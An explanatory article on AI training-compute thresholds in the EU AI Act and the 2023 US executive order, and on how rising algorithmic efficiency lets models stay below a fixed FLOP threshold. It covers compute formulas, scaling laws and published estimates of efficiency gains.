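# Algorithmic efficiency and the erosion of training-compute thresholds for AI

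## Training compute and why regulators count it

A training-compute threshold is a rule that attaches legal duties to an AI model once the computation used to train it passes a stated amount. Lawmakers use these thresholds to identify the few models that may be capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The thresholds are fixed numbers, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same test results with less computation. A few years after a threshold is set, a model below it can therefore match test results that once required exceeding it.

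The two best-known training-compute thresholds are in the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's client note *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes as the first working compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

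### Counting the operations

The unit in these rules is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication on numbers stored as digits plus an exponent. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training. It is easily confused with computer speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has covered and chip speed to how fast the car is going. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips.

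Developers do not need to watch the chips to know the total, because they can work it out from the design of the model. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training feeds it text in small pieces called tokens (about four characters each, in English, for Meta's Llama 3 models) and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the steps this takes in a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models:

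- The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition.
- The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, takes about twice as many, so 4 per parameter.

That makes 6 operations per parameter per token, and the total follows:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

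Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of pre-training text. Six times their product is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports. This is almost four times the EU threshold and well under the American one.

The same total can also be estimated from the hardware. Meta trained the model on up to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and in its main configuration each chip sustained about 400 trillion operations per second, around 41% of its peak. At that pace, 16,000 chips would need roughly 67 days of continuous running to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. PPC Land's trade-press report *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says the EU accepts both methods, tracking chip use and calculating from the architecture. A companion article, *Commission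 releases AI Act guidelines and Meta wont sign code of practice*, adds that the estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

The shortcut formula does well by that standard. It omits some of the work a Transformer does to relate each token to the earlier ones, but by Kaplan and colleagues' fuller count, the omission is about 4% for a model of Llama 3.1 405B's dimensions. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The formula needs adjusting for many newer systems that use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only these active parameters when it applies the formula.

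| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

A model's size is a poor guide to its training compute. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, yet it took more than five times as much compute to train because Alibaba used far more text.

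### Which training counts

Developers train a modern model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up most of its general knowledge of language and the world. In post-training, which Meta defines as any training outside pre-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions and suit human preferences, and improve particular skills such as coding. The 3.8 × 10^25 figure for Llama 3.1 405B covers only pre-training.

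How much this omission matters depends on the period. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They also cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. So in 2024 post-training used relatively little compute but could still greatly change what a model could do. Their percentages describe models of that time and can't be assumed to apply to models that developers have since post-trained for longer.

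Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for what to include in a count of training compute. Most published estimates cover the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later tuning. The AI Act counts all activities meant to improve the model before its release, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler favour counting only pre-training. They argue that other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same base model, and each new version would need a fresh measurement. They also argue that the evidence linking compute to performance comes from pre-training runs, so nobody has shown that the cumulative total predicts performance as well.

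Neither approach counts inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that a popular model's total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

### From compute to capability

Regulators care about capability, meaning what a model can do, which researchers usually measure by its scores on tests. Compute is of interest to them only because it helps to predict capability, and the basis for that prediction is a set of regularities that researchers call scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained many Transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and recorded the loss of each, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Over eight orders of magnitude of compute, the loss fell along a smooth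 curve:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute, assuming the developer divides it well between model size and data, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Because the exponent is small, the loss falls steadily but slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and twice the compute lowers it by only 3 or 4%. More recent treatments add a floor below which the loss cannot fall. One of these, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental settings.

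Pistillo and colleagues distinguish loss, a technical measure of error, from capability, which concerns concrete tasks such as passing a professional exam or answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. Meta tried to predict capability from compute before it trained its largest Llama model. It trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and used them to fit a curve from compute to the probability a model gives to the correct answer on a test. With the help of its older Llama 2 models, it then fitted a second curve from that probability to the test score. Extending both curves over about four orders of magnitude gave a forecast for the 405-billion-parameter model that was slightly too low.

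This is good evidence that a developer can predict roughly how well a model will perform before paying to train it. But the conditions were favourable, since Meta was forecasting its own model from smaller ones built to nearly the same recipe, and it showed the result for one test, ARC Challenge. A regulator comparing models from different companies cannot control the recipe. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Some capabilities also seem to appear in jumps while the loss declines smoothly, and the damage a capable model can do depends a good deal on who uses it and how well society can defend itself.

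### Why compute makes a convenient trigger

The case for using such a crude proxy is mostly practical, and largely a matter of timing. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but its developer can estimate the training compute months in advance by multiplying the planned parameters by the planned tokens, and has to do so anyway to book the chips and set the budget. A rule based on compute can therefore apply while training is still under way. For example, Heim and Koessler note that a developer that knows its run will cross the threshold can protect the model against theft from the first day.

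Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate. There are dozens of capability tests, they go out of date as models improve, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation could lower its score on one of them without making the model much weaker. Avoiding a compute threshold is harder, because with a given method the developer would have to train the model less, which generally makes it less capable.

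Regulators can also ask companies that rent out chips how much computing a developer has used. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and these companies can see a customer's usage without seeing the model's design or training data.

The expense of training a model above the threshold keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they call rather optimistic, and left out staff and earlier experiments. At the speed Meta got from its chips, the same rental price gives about $12.5 million for 10^25. A large technology company can afford that far more easily than a university group can. Smaller developers' models are far below the threshold. *UberWeb* lists Tri-7B, from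 Trillion Labs, at 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. As chips get cheaper, more small developers will be able to afford training runs above a fixed threshold, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

Because of these strengths and weaknesses, both articles conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter. Crossing it should trigger notification and closer testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the model needs. Lennart Heim co-wrote both articles, so their agreement is not fully independent. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a similar filter, requiring extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a large audience does not prove that a platform is harmful. Critics doubt that compute is good enough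 even as a first filter.

All of the arguments for compute hold only for a given training method. DeepMind used almost the same compute to train Gopher and Chinchilla, 5.5 and 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but Gopher has four times the parameters and was trained on about a quarter of the text. Gopher's proportions are in line with the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model and increasing the data only with the 0.27th power of compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated that a model of Gopher's size should have been trained on between 7 and 20 trillion tokens, depending on the fitting method, whereas Gopher was trained on 325 billion. Chinchilla came much closer to the balance of parameters and data recommended for its size. In Meta's own fit for Llama 3, the data grew with the 0.53th power of compute, about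 twice the 2020 exponent.

On those estimates, DeepMind could have trained a better model than Gopher with no extra chips and the same FLOP count by dividing the compute differently. Better data and better training algorithms can also improve a model without raising its FLOP count. What does a threshold fixed at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP still catch when the same compute produces a more capable model each year?

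## What falling compute requirements do to a fixed threshold

### The arithmetic

Researchers combine training compute and the efficiency of a developer's methods and data in a quantity that they call effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency × training compute

Efficiency is relative to a reference year. If one operation in 2026 achieves as much as three did in 2024, then efficiency in 2026 is 3 relative to 2024. A 2026 training run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP then has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and it should produce a model about as capable as one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. The EU AI Act counts only the operations actually performed, so its presumption of systemic risk would apply to the 2024 model but not to the similarly capable 2026 model.

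*The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, explains falling compute requirements with a graph of capability against training compute. Better methods move the curve to the left, so each level of capability takes less compute and the same compute produces a more capable model. This shift is usually called algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI prefers "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better data.

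A given capability always needs the same effective compute. So if efficiency grows by a constant factor g each year, the training compute for that capability must shrink by the same factor:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Here C(0) is the FLOP that the capability needs at the start and C(t) is what it needs t years later. Setting g^t equal to 2 gives the halving time, the time in which the requirement falls by half. In months, with ln for the natural logarithm:

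halving time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Suppose a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, initially takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU threshold. Once algorithmic efficiency has grown more than tenfold, developers can train a model with that capability while staying below the threshold.

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Halving time (months) | FLOP needed after 1 year | FLOP needed after 2 years | Months until below 10^25 |
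|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 |
| 6× | 4.6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 16× | 3.0 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 |
| 60× | 2.0 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 |

These four rates are illustrative, and the evidence for them comes later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year, and the other two rates lie in between. Even at the slowest rate, 3× a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

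The months in the last column are 12 × ln(C(0) / T) / ln g, where T is the threshold. The time a capability stays above the threshold therefore grows only with the logarithm of its initial margin. If compute requirements fall 3× a year, a capability that first needs 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the EU threshold, takes 50 months to fall below it, only twice as long as one that first needs 10^26. One that first needs 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP falls below in about four months. The capability in the example would have had no margin against the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order.

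Regulators do not know C(0) in advance, and the first model to show a capability gives only an upper limit on it, because its developer may have used more compute than necessary. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, describes a case from early 2025. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach a certain score on a combined index of tests. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level, apparently with far less compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used more compute than necessary, not because training had become ten times more efficient in a week. If the developer in the example above could have reached the capability with 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, the 25 months at 3× a year would shrink to 12.

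The formula also assumes that g stays constant, which is hard to believe for the higher rates over long periods. At 60× a year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 2.8 × 10^22 two years later, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Epoch AI raises the same doubt about a rate of 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI suggests that better data may be part of the explanation, and that some improvements save more compute at larger scales. If savings do depend on scale, so does g, and a small developer might gain less from the same improvement than a large one.

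### Who benefits from the savings

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new levels first.

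They illustrate the effects with an invented "Capability X" and three groups that each spend a constant amount. At the start, nobody can train a model with X. As efficiency improves, the largest developers gain the ability first, then companies with moderate budgets, and finally individuals and small research groups. By the time an individual can train a model with X, the largest developers can train much more capable ones.

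Their example has no numbers. To apply the erosion formula to it, suppose that the three groups can train with at most 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, and that X initially requires 3 × 10^26. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the largest developers reach X after one year, the middle group 25 months later, and the smallest group another 25 months after that. At 16× a year, each gap is 10 months. The gap depends only on g and the ratio between the compute budgets, so a group with a hundredth of the compute reaches X a little over four years later at the slower rate and 20 months later at the faster one.

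In this example, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers the first models with X, since their developers use 10^26 FLOP. Once the middle group can train a model with X using just under 10^25 FLOP, the threshold no longer covers all new models with X, and it covers fewer of them over time. The largest developers still use 10^26 FLOP on each run, so all their new models remain above the threshold. After 25 months of efficiency gains at 3× a year, each of those runs has ten times the effective compute it had when they first reached X. A fixed threshold can therefore keep covering the developers who discover new dangers long after it has stopped covering those who reproduce old ones.

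Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, and that society should use the gap before others catch up to prepare defences. Their basic model makes three assumptions, and they relax each of them:

- Spending stays constant. In practice the leaders have raised theirs much faster than anyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Rising budgets widen the leaders' advantage, though they don't slow the spread of a capability that already exists.
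- Everyone gets the same improvements. The leading companies have become reluctant to publish their methods, so other developers may have to wait for a leak or work out the same idea themselves. This slows the access effect.
- Developers can use only models that they have trained. If a company publishes a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2, anyone with suitable hardware can run it at once. Theft has the same result. No training threshold would cover these new users, because they haven't trained anything.

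Some dangers also don't depend on large general-purpose models. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which took about 10^20 FLOP to train. They suggest that tools like it could help someone design a biological weapon. For such dangers, C(0) is already far below any legal threshold, so falling compute requirements don't change whether the threshold covers them.

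Their analysis measures budgets in dollars, while thresholds count FLOP. A dollar buys more capability over time because chips get cheaper per operation and algorithms get more out of each operation, but only better algorithms lower the FLOP that a capability needs. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates of 1.3× a year for chips and 3× for algorithms, which together cut the cost of a given capability by about 3.9× a year. Heim and Koessler estimate chip costs of $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. At those rates, reaching the same capability two years later would cost about $4.6 million. Better algorithms account for a ninefold saving by reducing the run to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and cheaper chips account for the remaining 1.7×. Cheaper chips therefore let more developers cross a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let developers reach the same capability without crossing it.

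### Catching up is easier than going first

The formula needs a value for g, but people use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different rates, which Scher distinguishes. Frontier progress is how much of the improvement in the most capable models of each date comes from better methods. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute that later developers need to match an existing capability.

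Catch-up progress is easier to observe than frontier progress. Given a list of models with their release dates, test scores and estimated training compute, one can find the model that used the least compute to date at each performance level. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how good a model developers would have built with today's compute and the methods of some earlier year. Usually nobody has trained that model, so researchers train small models with the old methods, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate.

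Scher gives several reasons why the two rates may differ. Once a strong model exists, other developers can use its output to train smaller ones, a practice known as distillation. Its release also shows that the capability is achievable, which encourages competitors to try, and some of the methods may become public. Developers at the frontier have none of these aids. But if extra compute brings diminishing returns there, matching the effect of better algorithms would take an enormous amount of compute, so the frontier rate could in principle be high too.

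Distillation can make the compute requirement fall suddenly. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT while using about 3% of the compute. If the same ratio held for a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, a developer could get most of its capability from a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, as soon as the original was available to learn from. DistilBERT was an early demonstration on a much smaller model, so the ratio may not carry over. Someone must also train the larger model first, and a threshold would still cover that developer.

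How long a threshold can catch a fixed danger depends on the catch-up rate. Once one company has trained a model with the dangerous capability, the catch-up rate determines when a smaller developer can match it with less than 10^25 FLOP, while frontier progress helps determine how much better the company's next model will be. A regulator who used a frontier rate of 3× a year would expect the threshold to last 25 months, but it would last only 10 if developers were catching up at 16× a year.

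Heim and Koessler describe efficiency gains as a gradual improvement in technique, distinct from evasion, in which a developer deliberately keeps a model's training compute low to avoid the rules. The distinction matters for enforcement, because a developer that trains below the threshold by using better methods has done nothing wrong. But a model with dangerous capabilities poses the same risk whether or not its developer was trying to avoid the law.

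### Two aims that pull in opposite directions

Whether this is a problem depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, whatever they can do, has to rise because training runs keep growing, by about 4× a year in Heim and Koessler's account. One meant to cover every model that reaches a certain level of danger has to fall because methods keep improving. Scher and Thiergart make the same distinction when they ask how much computing power an international agreement would need to monitor. Watching the largest users of compute may be enough if the concern is the highest capabilities at a given time, but monitoring has to extend to smaller and smaller users if the concern is a fixed capability.

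A single number can serve both aims on the day it becomes law. Imagine that the largest training run is 10^26 FLOP, that regulators want to cover everything within a factor of ten of it, and that the danger they fear needs 10^25. All of this points to a threshold of 10^25. If the largest run then grows by 4× a year and the compute for the danger falls by 3×, the two aims call for very different thresholds within a few years:

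| Years after the law | A tenth of the largest run (FLOP) | Fixed threshold (FLOP) | Compute the danger needs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The ratio between the compute levels that suit the two aims grows by 12× a year, so after two years it is 144. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is then at five times the fixed threshold, although it used only about a thirtieth of the compute of the largest run. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP is well under the threshold, although it used almost three times as much compute as a dangerous model needs. The threshold is therefore too low to single out the largest runs and too high to catch all dangerous models.

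In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how quickly models would accumulate above a fixed threshold. They projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among training runs of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. Their median forecast is that 45 models would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025, 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306). By contrast, they expect a stable 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run at the time. The difference between their 2027 and 2028 medians implies roughly 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 alone, about three times as many as would come within that factor of ten. Raising the threshold once, to 10^26 FLOP, would only delay the growth, since their median count above that level rises from 24 at the end of 2026 to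 81 at the end of 2028.

These forecasts date from April 2025 and are less well supported than their intervals suggest. Kumar and Manning checked the method against the counts for 2020 to 2023 and found every count inside the 90% interval, but they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so the check is weak evidence that the method works for later years. Their data also leave out many less prominent models, which makes the medians more likely to be too low than too high. Some models above 10^25 are not subject to the EU Act, for example because they are available only outside Europe. Still, the count above a fixed threshold is cumulative, so it will grow as long as developers keep training models above it. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number added each year will grow as well.

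Counting the models that a fixed threshold misses is much harder, because it requires knowing which models are dangerous. Kumar and Manning's historical data do show how many models can fall just below a threshold. At the end of 2023, the database they used listed 19 models above 10^24 FLOP and only 4 above 10^25. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, developers with the newer methods could train a model with that capability at a scale that was already fairly common in 2023.

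Heim and Koessler list reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that the models it covers pose little risk, and growth in the number of small developers who would have to comply. Heim and Koessler attribute that growth to both cheaper computing and better algorithms, but a FLOP threshold counts operations, and only cheaper computing lowers the price of each one. Better algorithms can bring a small developer above the threshold only indirectly, by making a large training run worth paying for.

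Which aim deserves priority depends largely on whether an old danger remains dangerous once better models exist. Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers may be able to use their stronger models for defence, for example to find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. For such dangers, it may be enough to follow the frontier and let the threshold rise. Other capabilities favour the attacker. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks if performance hits a ceiling, as it did in handwritten digit recognition, where software passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A model that can already help a novice through every step of making a pathogen may be near such a ceiling. Later models would then add little to the danger, while each year more developers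 could train an equally dangerous model with less than 10^25 FLOP.

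## Efficiency estimates from 2012 to 2023

How long a fixed threshold lasts depends on g, the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. Researchers made the first estimates of g between 2020 and 2024, using models from 2012 to 2023. The best known is 3× a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher contrasts that figure with the 16× to 60× a year he finds for models from 2023 to 2025. The older estimates still matter because people keep quoting them and some of their statistical problems also affect newer estimates.

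### Matching AlexNet with less compute

The simplest way to measure efficiency is to pick an old result and count how many operations newer methods need to match it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this at OpenAI with AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts photographs into categories. AlexNet's success on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, started the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their version of AlexNet had the correct label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time.

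Hernandez and Brown trained newer image classifiers, mostly from public code, and noted when each first matched AlexNet's performance. The compute up to that point is the FLOP per training image times the number of images in the training set times the number of passes through the set. By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes and half the compute per pass. Over the seven years after AlexNet, the compute required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7× a year.

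Some of the researchers' choices affected this number considerably. They smoothed the schedule for reducing the learning rate, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. AlexNet had also almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there.

Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In machine translation, a Transformer from 2017 matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, which means the compute required halved about every six months. For the board game Go, the compute required fell eightfold in about a year, although Hernandez and Brown warn that this was largely the work of a single research group and may not be comparable to the progress of a whole field.

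Hernandez and Brown also thought that their method underestimated progress. It starts counting only once someone has reached a result, so it leaves out the improvements that made the result possible. AlexNet did what no earlier system had done, and scaling up earlier systems to match it might have taken an enormous amount of compute. In the terms used for thresholds, they measured catch-up progress at one fixed level of performance, not frontier progress.

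### A regression for image classifiers

Using a single accuracy level is also a weakness, because the result can depend on the level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times for several levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only the network's first guess. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88%. They concluded that the choice of level could change the result about tenfold. Most of that range comes from the 88% level, which is slightly above what the best recent models reached without extra training data. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time fell only from 7.7 to 5.4 months. AlexNet reached about 63%, so the choice of level probably explains little of the gap between these estimates and Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

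Erdil and Besiroglu's alternative was to fit one formula to 124 image classifiers, using the accuracy, training compute, amount of data and year of each. The formula has one term for compute and one for data. The compute term is

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(training compute)

The data term D has the same form. An S-shaped function converts each term to a value between 0 and 1, and the predicted accuracy is the product of the two values. The predicted accuracy is therefore low for a model with too little compute or too little data, even if it has plenty of the other.

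The coefficient α_compute describes how much more compute helps, and α_year describes how much a model gains simply from being a year newer. Their ratio shows how much extra compute one year of better methods is worth:

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 × α_compute / α_year

The fitted values were 0.154 and 0.159, which give a halving time of about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly refitting the formula to random samples of their data. The mean halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. This is a 2.5× gain per year, with a range from 1.4× to 10×.

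Part of the difference from Hernandez and Brown's estimate may come from the baseline. They ran a modern version of AlexNet, which they believed had better initial parameter values than the original. That would make the old method look more efficient than it was. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded such re-implementations and used the results in the original papers.

### Language models and the 3× figure

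The widely quoted figure of 3× a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who applied a similar method to language models. They began with the scaling law from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor below which the loss cannot fall. The other two terms are the errors that come from having a finite model and finite data, and A, B, α and β are constants. As it stands, the formula has no place for better methods. Ho and colleagues added one by supposing that each year of progress makes a parameter or a token count for more. They defined effective parameters and effective data as

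N_eff = N × e^(a × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b × (Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. They then put N_eff and D_eff in place of N and D in the scaling law. A 2022 model with the same N and D as a 2018 model now has a lower predicted loss, and the size of the difference tells them a and b.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up:

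halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / (a + b)

The fitted coefficients imply that a is about 0.06 and b about 0.9, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. Across many resamples of the data, the median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Almost all of the gain appears as better use of data, but the split between a and b is unreliable. When one rate was high in a resample, the other tended to be low, and only the combined rate, not a or b alone, differed from zero by a statistically significant margin.

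Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations of their own. They could use about 231, because many papers did not report everything the formula requires. They then kept at most three models from each paper, so that a few papers with many similar models would not dominate the fit. Each model was scored by its perplexity on one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank. Perplexity is e^L, and a lower value means that the model predicts the text better.

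The formula can take many forms. For example, the rate of progress might differ between the three collections, or progress might change the exponents α and β instead of multiplying N and D. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they fitted each version to all the models except one, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every model. The version they chose has separate constants A and B for each collection, a single rate of progress, and no floor E, because they could not estimate the floor precisely from their data. It explained about 91% of the variation in models left out of the fitting.

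Versions in which progress changes the exponents, so that the saving depends on the size of the training run, did nearly as well. The version Ho and colleagues chose assumes the saving is the same at every scale, which makes the frontier and catch-up rates equal by construction.

The conference version of the paper, published later in 2024, has different numbers. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula gives a halving time of 6.1 months, or nearly 4× a year. Pooling the results of all the main versions of the formula gives 7.5 months, which matches the familiar 3× a year.

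| Estimate | Halving time in months (interval) | Gain per year | Months for a tenfold fall in required compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 | 1.7× | 53 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 8.95 (3.55 to 25.40) | 2.5× | 30 (12 to 84) |
| Ho and colleagues, text, first version | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7× | 28 (15 to 48) |
| Ho and colleagues, text, conference version, preferred formula | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9× | 20 (11 to 38) |
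| Ho and colleagues, text, conference version, pooled | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0× | 25 (6 to 75) |

The intervals in the conference version cover 90%, and the earlier ones cover 95%. The last column shows how long the compute needed for a given capability would take to fall from 10^26 FLOP to the EU threshold of 10^25. On the pooled estimate, the range is six months to six years, and even that assumes the formula has the correct functional form. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of the very fast end.

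They also applied Hernandez and Brown's direct method to their language models. In the conference version, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large language model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match a later model, ALiBi, halved every 16.6 months. These rates, about 2× and 1.7× a year, are noticeably slower than the regression's, although few models were available for the comparison.

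### The 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues extended their rate over the years from 2014 to 2023 and estimated that better methods improved language models as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

The 22,000× figure is very sensitive to the halving time. A gain of that size over nine years implies a halving time of about 7.5 months. At 8.4 months the gain would be about 7,400×, a third as much, although each halving time is well within the other's margin of error.

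Nobody has observed a gain of this size either. The data from Ho and colleagues contain no case of even a 10,000-fold saving. They think this is partly because early researchers never trained the very large models, using older methods, that a direct comparison would need. But they also warn that some methods save compute only at large scale, and that their work gives no compelling evidence that a very small model can match a much larger one by using every modern improvement. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from the MIT FutureTech research group, later tested individual methods and attributed most of the gain to those whose savings grow with scale.

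Two calculations by Ho and colleagues show that efficiency gains were uneven. They estimated that the Transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2×, or 9.6× in the conference version, meaning that developers would have to multiply the compute of older designs by that factor to get the same result. That is roughly two years of average progress from a single invention. They also calculated that the Chinchilla recipe for dividing compute between parameters and data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for one the size of Google's much larger PaLM.

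### What the estimates leave out

All three studies measure only how well a model performs after its basic training. For language models, this excludes post-training and techniques such as asking a model to write out its reasoning, so the 3× figure doesn't include gains from either. Such improvements have since become a large part of progress. One example is reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's research page *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in August 2025 that these models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some tests.

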